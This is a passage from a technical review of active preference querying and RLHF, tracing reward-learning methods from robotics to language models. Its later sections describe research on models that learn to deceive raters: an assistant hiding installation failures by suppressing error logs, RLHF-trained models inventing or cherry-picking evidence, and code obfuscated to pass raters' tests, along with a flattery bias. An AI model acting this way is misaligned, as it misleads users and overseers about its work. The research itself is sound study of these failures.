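The robot studies used uncertainty mainly to decide what to ask next. Participants answered about 15 questions, so each wasted question mattered. Researchers have also tried active querying on neural networks since 2017, with mixed results. Gleave and Irving's ensembles did no better than random selection for summaries, which suggests that the advantage disappears with language models, but three studies from 2026 seem to contradict one another.

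### Early tests on neural reward models

Christiano and colleagues kept a simple form of active querying when they replaced the linear reward with a neural network. They trained three reward networks, each on a different random resample of the comparisons collected so far. The program drew ten candidate pairs of clips for every question it would ask. Each network predicted which clip the person would prefer, and the program kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation, and ideally would have chosen questions by the expected value of the information in the answer.

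To test the rule, they repeated the experiments with randomly chosen pairs. Simulated raters, which always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, supplied the labels. The effect of choosing by disagreement varied between tasks, and in some it made performance worse. They averaged only five runs per robotics task and three per game, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

Changing when the comparisons were collected had a clearer effect. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the agent learned bizarre behaviour. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless rallies. The researchers concluded that feedback has to continue while the agent learns. In these experiments, the timing of the questions mattered more than how uncertain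 the networks were about them.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), a team with several of the same members, soon gave up active querying and chose clips at random. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* reports that ensemble-based selection did not improve on random selection and slowed updates to the reward model. Giving the agent human demonstrations first typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that require a lot of exploration, the agent made no progress from preferences alone.

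Those two games suggest a limit on any selection rule of this kind. An agent that explores badly produces very similar clips, so even the best pair provides little information. Sadigh and colleagues' driving program did not have this problem because it constructed its own trajectories.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) obtained a better result for active querying in *B-Pref*. Two of the four authors, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, had also worked on robot reward learning. The team built simulated teachers with different weaknesses, such as giving the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time or paying most attention to the end of a clip. They compared selection rules on a task in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk. Over ten runs, choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement or by the entropy of a single network's prediction worked better than choosing at random, but choosing pairs for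 variety did not.

When a teacher could rate two clips as equally good, it did so more often for uncertain pairs than for random ones, but the robot still learned more from the uncertain pairs. If two clips look different and the teacher rates them equally, the reward model learns that their rewards are close. Volume removal had a different flaw, since it could ask about two identical motions. Lee and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the effects of such design choices depend on the task, and the methods they tested often did badly when teachers gave wrong answers.

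### Three results from 2026

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit from active selection in language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The study used online DPO, in which the model keeps writing new answers during training, a judge labels pairs of them, and the model trains on those labels. It compared random pairs with pairs chosen by a program. The program first picked the prompts for which the model's answers had the highest entropy, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in the model's implicit reward, which DPO calculates from how far the model has moved from its starting point.

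The table gives their results for harmlessness training with GPT-5-mini as the judge, averaged over three runs. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the trained model to its starting version. The last two columns show the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Model | Win rate, random pairs | Win rate, selected pairs | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, selected |
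|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% | +0.3 | +0.8 |

The two methods were closer when Skywork, a strong open reward model, was the judge. Random pairs gave win rates of 77, 61 and 74 per cent, compared with 73, 62 and 73 per cent for selected pairs. A full cycle of generating answers, choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds without it.

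Selection did protect some models from collapse. When the judge was Beaver-7B, a reward model trained for safety, Gemma lost an average of 9.6 points of benchmark accuracy with random pairs and none with selected ones. The random-pair results had a standard deviation of 15.9 points across three runs, which suggests that only one run collapsed. Oh and colleagues give an example with this model and judge in which the average answer shrank from 206 characters to zero while the win rate rose from 50 to over 70 per cent, presumably because an empty answer contains nothing harmful. They describe the protection as much weaker in stronger models. But with their weakest judge, Llama also lost an average of 11.5 points with random pairs and only 0.9 with selected ones.

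*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) found a very large benefit. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with their algorithm on fewer than 20,000 labels matched the win rate of standard offline RLHF with 200,000. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) generated preference data with a pool of 30 open models and used it to train an 8-billion-parameter model. Their best selection rules gave equal or better results with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data.

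| Study | Source of the answers | What the rule selects | Comparison | Rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | The model in training | High-entropy prompts, then large gaps in implicit reward | Random pairs, also online | Reward models and GPT-5 models |
| Asghari and colleagues | The model in training, 16 answers per prompt | Disagreement among 100 reward estimates | Offline RLHF | Reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro |
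| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 models from 12 families | Several rules, the best of which seek large gaps in quality | Random pairs and fixed rules | A large language model |

No people answered questions in any of these experiments. Asghari and colleagues' simulated rater came closest, since it was trained on real human feedback. But it drew its answers from the Bradley-Terry model, which the algorithm also assumes, and the same rater then computed the win rates. Like the robot simulations, the study therefore measures how quickly an algorithm learns the preferences of a rater whose answers follow a known model.

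### The rules look for different things

All three studies call their method active learning, but only some of their rules for choosing questions resemble the robot's. The robot looked for a question whose answer it could not predict but the person could give easily. The rule that Oh and colleagues tested doesn't do this at either stage. A prompt has high entropy if the model could answer it in many ways, so a request for a poem would have high entropy even if the developers knew exactly what kind of poem people like.

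The second stage looks even less like information gain. If the model's implicit rewards for two responses differ by 4, the noisy-choice model gives a probability of 0.98 that the rater will choose the response with the higher reward. If the model's estimate is right, the rater's answer carries at most 0.13 bits of information.

The DPO loss suggests that such pairs may also be poor training examples. Suppose that the model's implicit reward for the answer the judge chose is already higher than for the rejected one by a margin m. The strength of the update from that pair is proportional to

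1 / (1 + exp(m))

The strength of the update is 0.5 when the model has no preference and 0.02 when the judge picks the answer that the model ranked higher by a margin m of 4. If the judge picks the other answer, the strength is 0.98. Large-margin pairs therefore produce a big update when the judge contradicts the model and hardly any when the judge agrees, so their labels are largely wasted if the judge mostly agrees.

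Weaker updates would fit the GPT-5-mini results, where selected pairs led to lower win rates but slightly better benchmark scores. They can't explain everything, because with the weakest judge, all three models still reached win rates of about 97 per cent with the selected pairs, without a collapse. Oh and colleagues tested only this one selection rule, so their study is good evidence against the rule but weaker evidence against active querying in general.

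Asghari and colleagues' rule is much closer to the robot's. Their reward model is an ensemble of many small output networks, called heads, that share one large network. One head gives the ordinary reward estimate. Another 100 represent uncertainty, and each adds the output of a fixed random network to that of a network trained on the labels. The heads come to agree where there is plenty of data, because the trained networks can compensate for the random ones, but the random networks keep the heads' outputs different where data is scarce. The additional networks increase the number of parameters by less than 5 per cent.

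For each prompt, the language model writes 16 answers, which can be paired in 120 ways. Each of the 100 heads gives a probability that the rater will prefer one answer to the other, and the program sends the rater the pair for which these probabilities have the highest variance:

choose y₁ and y₂ to maximise the variance, over heads, of P(y₁ preferred to y₂)

This avoids the flaw in volume removal, because every head gives two identical answers a probability of 0.5 and the variance is therefore zero. Treating the two hypotheses in the cups example as two heads gives a variance of 0.145 for the feature difference (2,−2), 0.094 for (2,−1), and zero for both (1,1) and (0,0). Information gain ranks these questions in the same order.

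Asghari and colleagues illustrate the rule with a prompt that asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." A choice between the first two gives almost no information about which answer is right.

This is nearly the rule that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, with 100 heads instead of three networks. The heads share the large network, so they may all miss a property that it fails to represent, as happened with the ensembles that rewarded lists. Such an error does less direct harm when the heads are used only to choose questions, because the result is a missed opportunity to learn. But active querying is therefore least likely to reveal properties that the reward model has no features for.

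The resemblance to the robot's rule is not good evidence that the idea came from robotics, because Asghari and colleagues build on research into bandits (problems of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown rewards) and do not cite the driving study. In *COACT*, by contrast, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) describe early work on active preference learning as focused on robotics and autonomous systems, and cite both Sadigh and colleagues' driving study and Bıyık and Sadigh's batch method.

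### How much of the tenfold gain comes from the questions?

Asghari and colleagues compare their algorithm with offline RLHF, but the two differ in when the models are updated as well as in how pairs are chosen. In the offline version, the original model writes all the answers, and developers fit the reward model and train the language model only after collecting every label. The new algorithm updates both models after each batch of 64 labels, so later questions concern answers from an improved model. Christiano and colleagues had already found that updating the models during label collection matters a great deal.

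To separate the two effects, Asghari and colleagues also ran an online version that picked two of the 16 answers at random. It differed from the full algorithm mainly in how it chose pairs. The full algorithm also used a slightly larger network for its ordinary reward estimate, but they found that a larger network did not help the other versions. The version with random pairs did much better than offline RLHF, and active selection did better still. They plot the results as curves and describe both gains as enormous, but give no number for either. So the benefit of choosing questions well is at most the tenfold figure, and could be a good deal smaller.

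Asghari and colleagues also had to change the online version's training rule. For each answer, the language model receives a signal equal to the predicted probability that the answer beats another, minus a half. They added a small positive constant to this signal. Without the constant, performance rose for a while and then collapsed, as it had with earlier online algorithms. Lowering the learning rate or reverting to an earlier copy of the model avoided the collapse but gave worse results. Some of the saving in labels therefore comes from more stable training, which has nothing to do with uncertainty.

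This explains much of the apparent conflict with Oh and colleagues' results. Both of their methods were online, so even random selection had the advantage that offline RLHF lacked. They suggest that answers from the current model are informative enough for random selection to work well. They also trained the language model directly on the labelled pairs, without a reward model. When Asghari and colleagues tried online training without a reward model, it improved somewhat on offline RLHF but was not competitive with their other online versions.

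Asghari and colleagues also project that their algorithm with a million labels would match offline RLHF with a billion, a gain of 1,000 times. They fitted the win rate w after n labels with the formula

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

where a and b are constants for each algorithm and b sets how fast the win rate approaches 1. Under this formula, the advantage of the faster algorithm grows with n, at a rate that depends on the ratio of the two values of b. Going from 10 times at 20,000 labels to 1,000 times at a million implies a ratio of about 2.2. With a ratio of 1.8, the gain at a million would be about 230 times. The projection is therefore very sensitive to the fit, and a billion labels is 5,000 times as many as the 200,000 in the experiments. It also assumes that neither algorithm levels off before it wins every comparison.

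### When the labelled pair is also a training example

Neither motion in a robot's question has to be good, because the robot discards both once the person has answered and plans a new one. DPO instead trains the language model on the labelled pair itself, so a pair can be informative about what people want and still be a poor example to learn from.

Melikidze and colleagues' results show the difference most clearly. For each prompt, 30 models each wrote an answer, a selection rule picked two, and an AI judge scored those two answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. The researchers trained a language model by DPO and, separately, an ordinary reward model on each set of pairs. The gains below are over starting scores of 0.506 for the language model, averaged over four benchmarks, and 0.290 for the reward model on RewardBench 2, a test of how well it ranks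 answers. The researchers treat differences below 0.008 for the language model and 0.02 for the reward model as noise.

| Rule | Pair it selects | Answers judged per prompt | Language-model gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | The pair whose outcome is most uncertain | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two answers that might each be the best | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
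| MaxMin | The best and worst, after judging all of them | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | Answers from a large and a small Qwen model | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | One answer that might be the best and one that might be the worst | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

InfoMax, the nearest equivalent to the robot's rule, did worse than random selection for training the language model and slightly better for training the reward model, though by less than the noise threshold. The rules that selected for large gaps in quality did far better on the language model. With 5,000 to 10,000 labels, the two new ones (the last two rows) did better than random selection did with 60,000. The reduction in labels was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 to match the benchmark scores from the full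 dataset without active selection.

Melikidze and colleagues attribute the advantage of large gaps to reduced noise. When one answer is clearly better, the judge is less likely to choose the wrong one, and the model gets a clear example of what to do and what to avoid. Double Thompson sampling finds good answers but often pairs two strong ones, so the contrast between them is small.

DeltaQwen's results suggest much of this benefit needs neither an uncertainty estimate nor a judge. The method treats a 32-billion-parameter model's answer as better than a 0.6-billion-parameter model's, and with DPO it gave the largest gain in the table. But its data was poor for training a reward model, and it did much worse with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO. With enough random pairs, both of these alternatives worked well. The one-sixth figure therefore depends partly on the training method.

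The benefit also depends on the pool of answers. Melikidze and colleagues used thirty models of very different sizes, which will usually produce both a good answer and a bad one, so large gaps are easy to find. Oh and colleagues chose among several answers from one model, which are likely to be closer in quality. They also measured the gap by the implicit reward of the model in training, whereas Melikidze and colleagues used a separate reward model. The language model may not yet have learned a distinction that a separate model scores as a large gap, so the DPO update can still be strong. This would explain why seeking large gaps helped in one study and not in the other.

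With a reward model, the pairs shown to the rater also need not be the pairs used to train the language model. Asghari and colleagues send the rater the pair on which the heads disagree most, then train the language model on several pairs, including the answers with the highest and lowest estimated rewards among the 16. The rater compares those two only if they are also the most informative pair. This resembles the robot's separation of asking a question from planning a motion, and it may explain why an information-seeking rule worked for them but failed when Melikidze and colleagues combined it with DPO.

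### Whether to ask about close calls

Looking for large gaps may be the wrong approach if the aim is an accurate reward model. Zhao and Jun study this case in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), using a model very similar to the robot's. They describe each pair by a fixed list of features, z, and assume that the probability of choosing the first answer depends on w·z for some unknown weights w. They want to predict the preferred answer correctly for every pair in a collection, using as few labels as possible.

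Earlier researchers had applied the statistical theory of experimental design to this problem. A D-optimal design chooses questions to make the region of plausible weights as small as possible. A G-optimal design minimises the uncertainty about the most uncertain pair. Zhao and Jun object that both depend only on how uncertain the reward gap is, not on where it lies. Suppose the gap for one pair is probably between 1 and 5, and for another between −0.3 and 0.7. A G-optimal design would give priority to the first pair because its range is wider. But the first answer in that pair is almost certainly better, while either answer in the second pair could be.

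Zhao and Jun therefore divide the uncertainty about each pair by the size of its true gap and choose questions to make the largest of these ratios as small as possible. The true gaps are unknown, so in practice an algorithm must estimate them as labels arrive. They prove that the number of labels needed is close to the minimum possible for the particular set of pairs, provided the true gaps are not too large. They also report better efficiency than existing methods on real and synthetic preference data.

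This advice is close to the opposite of Melikidze and colleagues', partly because they disagree about what the labels are for. It can take many labels to tell which of two similar answers is better. If the true gap is 0.2, a rater following the noisy-choice model picks the better answer 55 per cent of the time, and establishing which is better from that pair alone would take about 380 labels. Choosing the worse answer would lose only 0.2 units of reward. The objection to information gain in *Active Preference Learning* applies here too, since a program can use its questions on distinctions that hardly affect behaviour. In reply to a version of this argument, Zhao and Jun say that a reward model should rank all answers correctly, including those below the best. How much that matters depends on which answers the language model will produce during training.

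Their proofs also require that no pair is exactly tied and that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, as in the robot studies. Close calls are also the questions that real raters find hardest.

### What a saved label is worth

Active querying is worthwhile only if labels cost more than the computation needed to choose them. Write c for the cost of a label, s for the extra cost of selecting a pair, and k for the factor by which selection reduces the number of labels. Selection saves money if

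s < (k − 1)c

For example, suppose selecting a pair costs 20 cents. If an expert charges $20 per label, selection pays for itself once it reduces the number of labels by about 1 per cent. If an AI judge charges one cent per label, selection has to reduce the number by a factor of more than 21, a larger reduction than either of the positive studies measured.

Even when people provided the labels, labeling could cost about as much as computation. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari comparisons took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. The computation for the same experiment cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns. Labels from a language model are usually cheaper still, so the extra computation in Oh and colleagues' method is hard to justify.

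Melikidze and colleagues found that selection can still save an AI judge some work. DeltaUCB did at least as well as MaxMin with two judged answers per prompt instead of 30. However, all 30 models still had to write an answer first. The researchers acknowledge that they save only on labelling and that generating the answers takes substantial computation. They suggest choosing which models to ask before generating anything.

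Some of the evidence for active selection comes from tasks such as mathematics, where a program can often check the final answer and developers may not need preference labels. Xu, Parmar and colleagues compared several selection rules on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After four rounds of training, one of their models solved 34.6 per cent of problems with randomly selected pairs and 39.4 per cent with a rule that combined entropy and certainty about the preference. Oh and colleagues' study used similar criteria. On MATH, a harder set, random selection and the combined rule scored about the same after the first round, at 11.4 and 11.3 per cent.

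Their own method, CoAct, divides the labelling between the model and an outside source. The model answers each problem several times. If most of its answers agree, it usually labels the pair itself, treating the most common answer as correct. The outside source labels the problems on which the answers vary most, and some where the answers agree but the problem differs from those the model is known to have solved correctly. CoAct reached 43.6 per cent on GSM8K. Like the system that sent doubtful comparisons to DeepSeek-R1, CoAct uses the uncertainty estimate to decide who should label a pair as well as which pairs to label.

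Developers of open models choose their pairs deliberately, but mostly by fixed rules. Melikidze and colleagues report that Zephyr, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 were trained on data in which several models answered each prompt, an AI judge scored or ranked the answers, and a fixed procedure selected a pair. Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 used the DeltaQwen approach, which pairs an answer from a large model with one from a small model. None of these procedures uses the reward model's uncertainty to choose pairs. Asghari and colleagues took their prompts from a collection that Google routinely uses after pretraining, but they do not report using their algorithm to train a released model.

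The case for active querying is strongest where neither an AI judge nor a program can replace the person answering the questions. Zhao and Jun give the example of medical assistance, where each label may need an expert's careful judgement. The same applies when a system has to learn what a particular user wants, because that user may be willing to answer 15 questions but not 15,000.

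## Do people who rate text behave as the robot methods assume?

The noisy-choice model treats mistakes as random, whether people are comparing robot motions or paragraphs. Random mistakes cancel out over enough answers, but a consistent bias does not.

Suppose two answers are equally good except that one flatters the user, and raters choose the flattering one 55 per cent of the time, a bias that would be hard to spot in any one rater's work. The reward model learns a gap of log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, in favour of flattery, and more labels make that estimate more precise without removing the bias. Training then amplifies it. If λ, the weight on the drift penalty, is 0.05, the best model under the penalised objective multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by exp(0.20/0.05), or about 55.

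### A choice rule older than either field

In Bradley and Terry's 1952 model, each item has a positive strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its strength divided by the pair's total. Luce extended the rule in 1959 to choices among any number of options. Writing each strength as exp(r) gives the formula that roboticists and language-model developers use. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) note that economists and psychologists call it the Luce-Shepard choice rule. They list recent work that relies on it, including Sadigh and colleagues' driving study, Christiano and colleagues' simulated robots, and the papers behind InstructGPT and several other chatbots.

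Both fields took the rule from this older work. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* points out that papers on RLHF rarely mention inverse reinforcement learning, the closest relative of the robot methods, and attributes this to RLHF having developed through engineering. It also warns that the optimisation methods come from control theory, where success is clearly defined, and that assumptions carried over from there can become blind spots when applied to language.

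Researchers may have used the rule for a long time without checking it against people's behaviour. In a talk, *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, Knox described the usual model's account of what drives people's preferences, a key part of the model, as unstudied and unvalidated.

### Two kinds of teacher

A participant in a robot study typically says what she wants from a motion she has just watched, whereas a paid rater reads text meant for someone else and applies the developer's written instructions about what that person should get. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, observe that raters may interpret the same instructions differently. They are then judging by different objectives, and the data doesn't record the difference. Raters may also lack the time or knowledge to check what they read.

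Participants in robot studies can also be working to someone else's standard, as they were when Bajcsy and colleagues chose the goal for them. And some people who rate text judge by their own standard. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing language models, submit their own prompts and choose between two answers. They don't have to guess what another person wants, but a visitor who asks a question because she doesn't know the answer will have trouble telling which reply is correct.

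### Do people compare outcomes or decisions?

Knox and colleagues tested what people attend to when they compare two short clips of behaviour. Under the usual assumption, which they call partial return, people add up the reward collected during each clip. Their alternative is regret, which measures how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable effects,

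regret = best total possible from the start − (reward in the clip + best total possible from the end)

Suppose two clips of the cup-carrying arm begin in the same position, from which the best achievable total is 6. In clip A, the arm moves fast and earns 3, but the cup ends up about to hit a wall, and the most the arm can earn afterwards is −10. In clip B, the arm slows down and earns 1, and it can still earn 5 afterwards. Partial return is 2 points higher for A, so the noisy-choice model predicts that people pick A 88 per cent of the time. Regret is 13 for A and 0 for B, so a person who compares regret would almost always pick B.

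Knox and colleagues tested which account fits by recruiting people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and teaching them a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid. The van earned 50 dollars for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and paid small costs on the way. After dropping people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts these preferences, and guessing gives a loss of 0.69. The loss was 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.57 for the regret model. Rewards learned from the preferences using the regret model also led to better behaviour.

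The regret model predicted people's choices better than the other model, but neither predicted them well. The two losses correspond roughly to giving each actual choice a probability of 0.54 and 0.57, against 0.50 for a coin toss, although "no preference" answers lower both figures. The regret model keeps the logistic curve of the noisy-choice model, so the study tested what people compare but not whether that curve describes their errors. The participants had just learned the reward from the experimenters, so they resemble the robot volunteers more than they resemble someone rating an essay.

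For a single text response, it makes little difference whether raters compare reward or regret. Both answers start from the same prompt and end the rated episode, so the best possible totals are equal at the start and zero at the end, and the answers differ in regret by as much as they differ in reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), a follow-up by Knox and others, explains that the same chatbot training code can be interpreted either way. Developers train a model to give the highest-scoring response at each turn, ignoring later turns. This is hard to justify if raters compare only immediate outcomes, because an early response can spoil the rest of a conversation, but it is right if they compare regret, because their ratings already take later consequences into account.

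The interpretation matters if developers add up scores over a whole conversation or a long task. A reward model could give every response an extra point without fitting the comparisons any worse, and a language model trained on the total would then score higher by prolonging the conversation. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* found a similar problem in simulated grids, where an agent had no reason to finish if it could keep collecting positive learned reward by circling back to the same place. Two ways of using the scores performed differently in 75 runs, and the better one could be predicted in 73 of them from whether such a loop existed and whether the agent ought to finish. This finding has little bearing on ordinary RLHF, but it could become relevant as language models take on work with many steps.

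### How wrong can the model of the person be?

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this for demonstrations. They measured the error in the human model by the KL divergence between how the person acts and how the robot's model predicts the person will act, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

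The paper also proves a negative result for tasks with continuous actions. Whatever model of the person the robot assumes and whatever demonstrations it has recorded, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from that model in every situation, but whose true reward is so far from the inferred one that the squared error exceeds half its maximum possible value. The proof constructs a person who behaves as the robot expects, except that under certain rewards they are strongly drawn to exactly the actions the robot recorded. Each pull covers such a narrow range of actions that it hardly changes the person's overall behaviour, but it completely changes what the recorded actions imply about their reward.

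Real people are unlikely to have quirks that match the dataset, and Hong and colleagues show that a natural condition excludes them. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. The formal version, strong log-concavity, requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards in the reward parameters by at least some amount c. Then

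average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

With c = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04, and halving the divergence halves this limit. Some simple navigation problems don't meet the condition, but the experimental results were reassuring. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control, then collected demonstrations from ten real people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. The error in the inferred reward fell as the assumed human model came closer to the real players.

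Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, had reached a more pessimistic conclusion about large errors. In their simulations, when the robot knew which bias a person had, some biases made the reward easier to infer and others made it harder. Treating everyone as a noisy-choice person impaired inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one of their grids, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she cannot see a better one further off, and the robot concludes that the distant reward can't be much better. The two studies are compatible, because mistaking ignorance for indifference is far too large an error in the human model for Hong and colleagues' limit to be reassuring.

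How much of this applies to language models depends on the form of the reward. When the reward is a weighted sum and the compared options differ in every feature, the noisy-choice formula comes close to meeting the log-concavity condition. A neural network reward generally doesn't meet it, because the network's parameters interact and very different settings can produce the same scores. The experiments also inferred a single number each time, such as the position of the landing pad. The reassuring result is therefore limited to small feature spaces, but the flattery calculation shows that the warning about consistent bias applies beyond them.

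### Averaging over people who disagree

The robot studies mostly learned a separate reward for each person. Language-model developers usually pool many raters' answers and fit one reward to all of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's answer but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is a common example.

Their main example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose one unit of value from the information and 20 per cent gain 20 units. Including it then gains users 3.2 units on average. But 80 per cent of comparisons favour leaving it out, so the reward model wrongly scores leaving it out higher, by log(0.8/0.2),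 or about 1.4. The error arises because comparisons record which option each person prefers but not how much it matters to them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. If 60 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A, then B scores 70 per cent and A scores 60 per cent, so B ranks first even though most raters prefer A.

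| Answer | Average chance of winning, honest raters | If A's supporters pretend to prefer C to B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.50 |

When raters are honest, the learned reward ranks B first even though a majority prefers A, but only because C is in the comparison. A's supporters can reverse the result by lying about C. Siththaranjan and colleagues also conclude that raters in RLHF generally can have an incentive to misreport what they think.

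The ordinary inconsistency of a volunteer in a robot study does not cause this problem. If the hidden influences add the same kind of random variation to every answer, the learned ranking matches the average of people's true values. The problem arises when an influence affects some answers more than others, as income does with the Pell Grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average values from comparisons alone, no matter how many there are.

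A method can at least detect the disagreement. Distributional preference learning has the reward model output a range of possible scores for each answer, and a cautious developer can judge an answer by the bottom of its range. The range reflects conflict among the labels, not epistemic uncertainty. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They then gave the reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into producing harmful content, and counted how often each model preferred the harmful answer.

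| Reward model | Labels used | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, bottom 1% of the range | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious reward's rate was roughly half that of the standard model trained on both kinds of label, and its accuracy was two points lower. The researchers scored existing answers and did not train a chatbot against the cautious reward, so these results don't show whether the benefit would remain after optimisation.

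### Raters who see only part of the work

People misjudged the simulated robot hand because they saw only a flat picture of it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a general account of such cases in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They keep the noisy-choice model but assume the rater compares what she believes happened, given what she can see, rather than what actually happened.

In their main example, an assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages, so if the log is silent, the rater can't tell whether the assistant never attempted the installation or tried, failed and hid the failure. Suppose she values an untouched system at 0, a visible failure at −3 and a hidden failure at −4. If she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a silent log conceals a failure, she values it at −0.4 and chooses it over a visible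 failure 93 per cent of the time. If she knew the assistant had hidden a failure, she would choose that outcome over a visible failure only 27 per cent of the time. Training on her answers therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors. The incentive reverses only when she thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 75 per cent.

Too much suspicion has its own cost. In a second example, a successful installation produces no message, and a distrustful rater assumes that nothing happened. The assistant learns to print long logs that the user would rather not see. Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and this one overjustification, and they prove that at least one must occur whenever partial observation leads training to a worse policy and the rater's view is fixed by what happened. The reasoning is short. For any behaviour,

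apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

If the trained behaviour looks better to the rater than the best behaviour but is really worse, the rater either overestimates it more than the best behaviour or underestimates it less.

One remedy is to include in the reward model what the rater could see and what she would have concluded from it. In four small simulated cases, standard RLHF chose a wrong action every time, while a version given the rater's beliefs found the best action in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck. In the fourth case, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so no feedback could reveal how the rater valued the difference. Lang and colleagues prove that where there is no such ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the reward. Hong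 and colleagues offered similar reassurance for demonstrations.

This is a better case of transfer than the shared choice rule. Lang and colleagues, who include Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, present their model of the rater as an instance of Jeon and colleagues' framework, in which the rater's beliefs link what she sees to what she chooses. They used a concept developed for robots to derive a result about RLHF that also covers DPO. Their evidence still comes from a synthetic rater in tiny tasks, and for a real system someone would have to find out what each rater believes about thousands of lines of output.

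### Persuasion and flattery

A model trained on the approval of people who can't fully check its work might learn to persuade them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that this happens without anyone intending it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then judged 250 outputs per task from before and after training. The 35 people who judged the answers, hired on the freelance site Upwork, had three minutes per answer and earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students judged the programs and had ten minutes for each.

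| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, points | Raters' error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness hardly improved. Wen and colleagues describe question-answering models that invented or cherry-picked evidence. They also describe programs that became harder to read while still passing the simple tests raters tended to write.

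An error rate of 58.5 per cent would matter for the noisy-choice model because, under that model, even a careless person choosing between a right and a wrong answer should be wrong at most half the time. A higher rate means that something is biasing her toward the wrong answer. The raters were also in a position much like the one Lang and colleagues describe. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and reading one in three minutes would require several times the normal reading speed, so the raters judged largely by the model's own argument.

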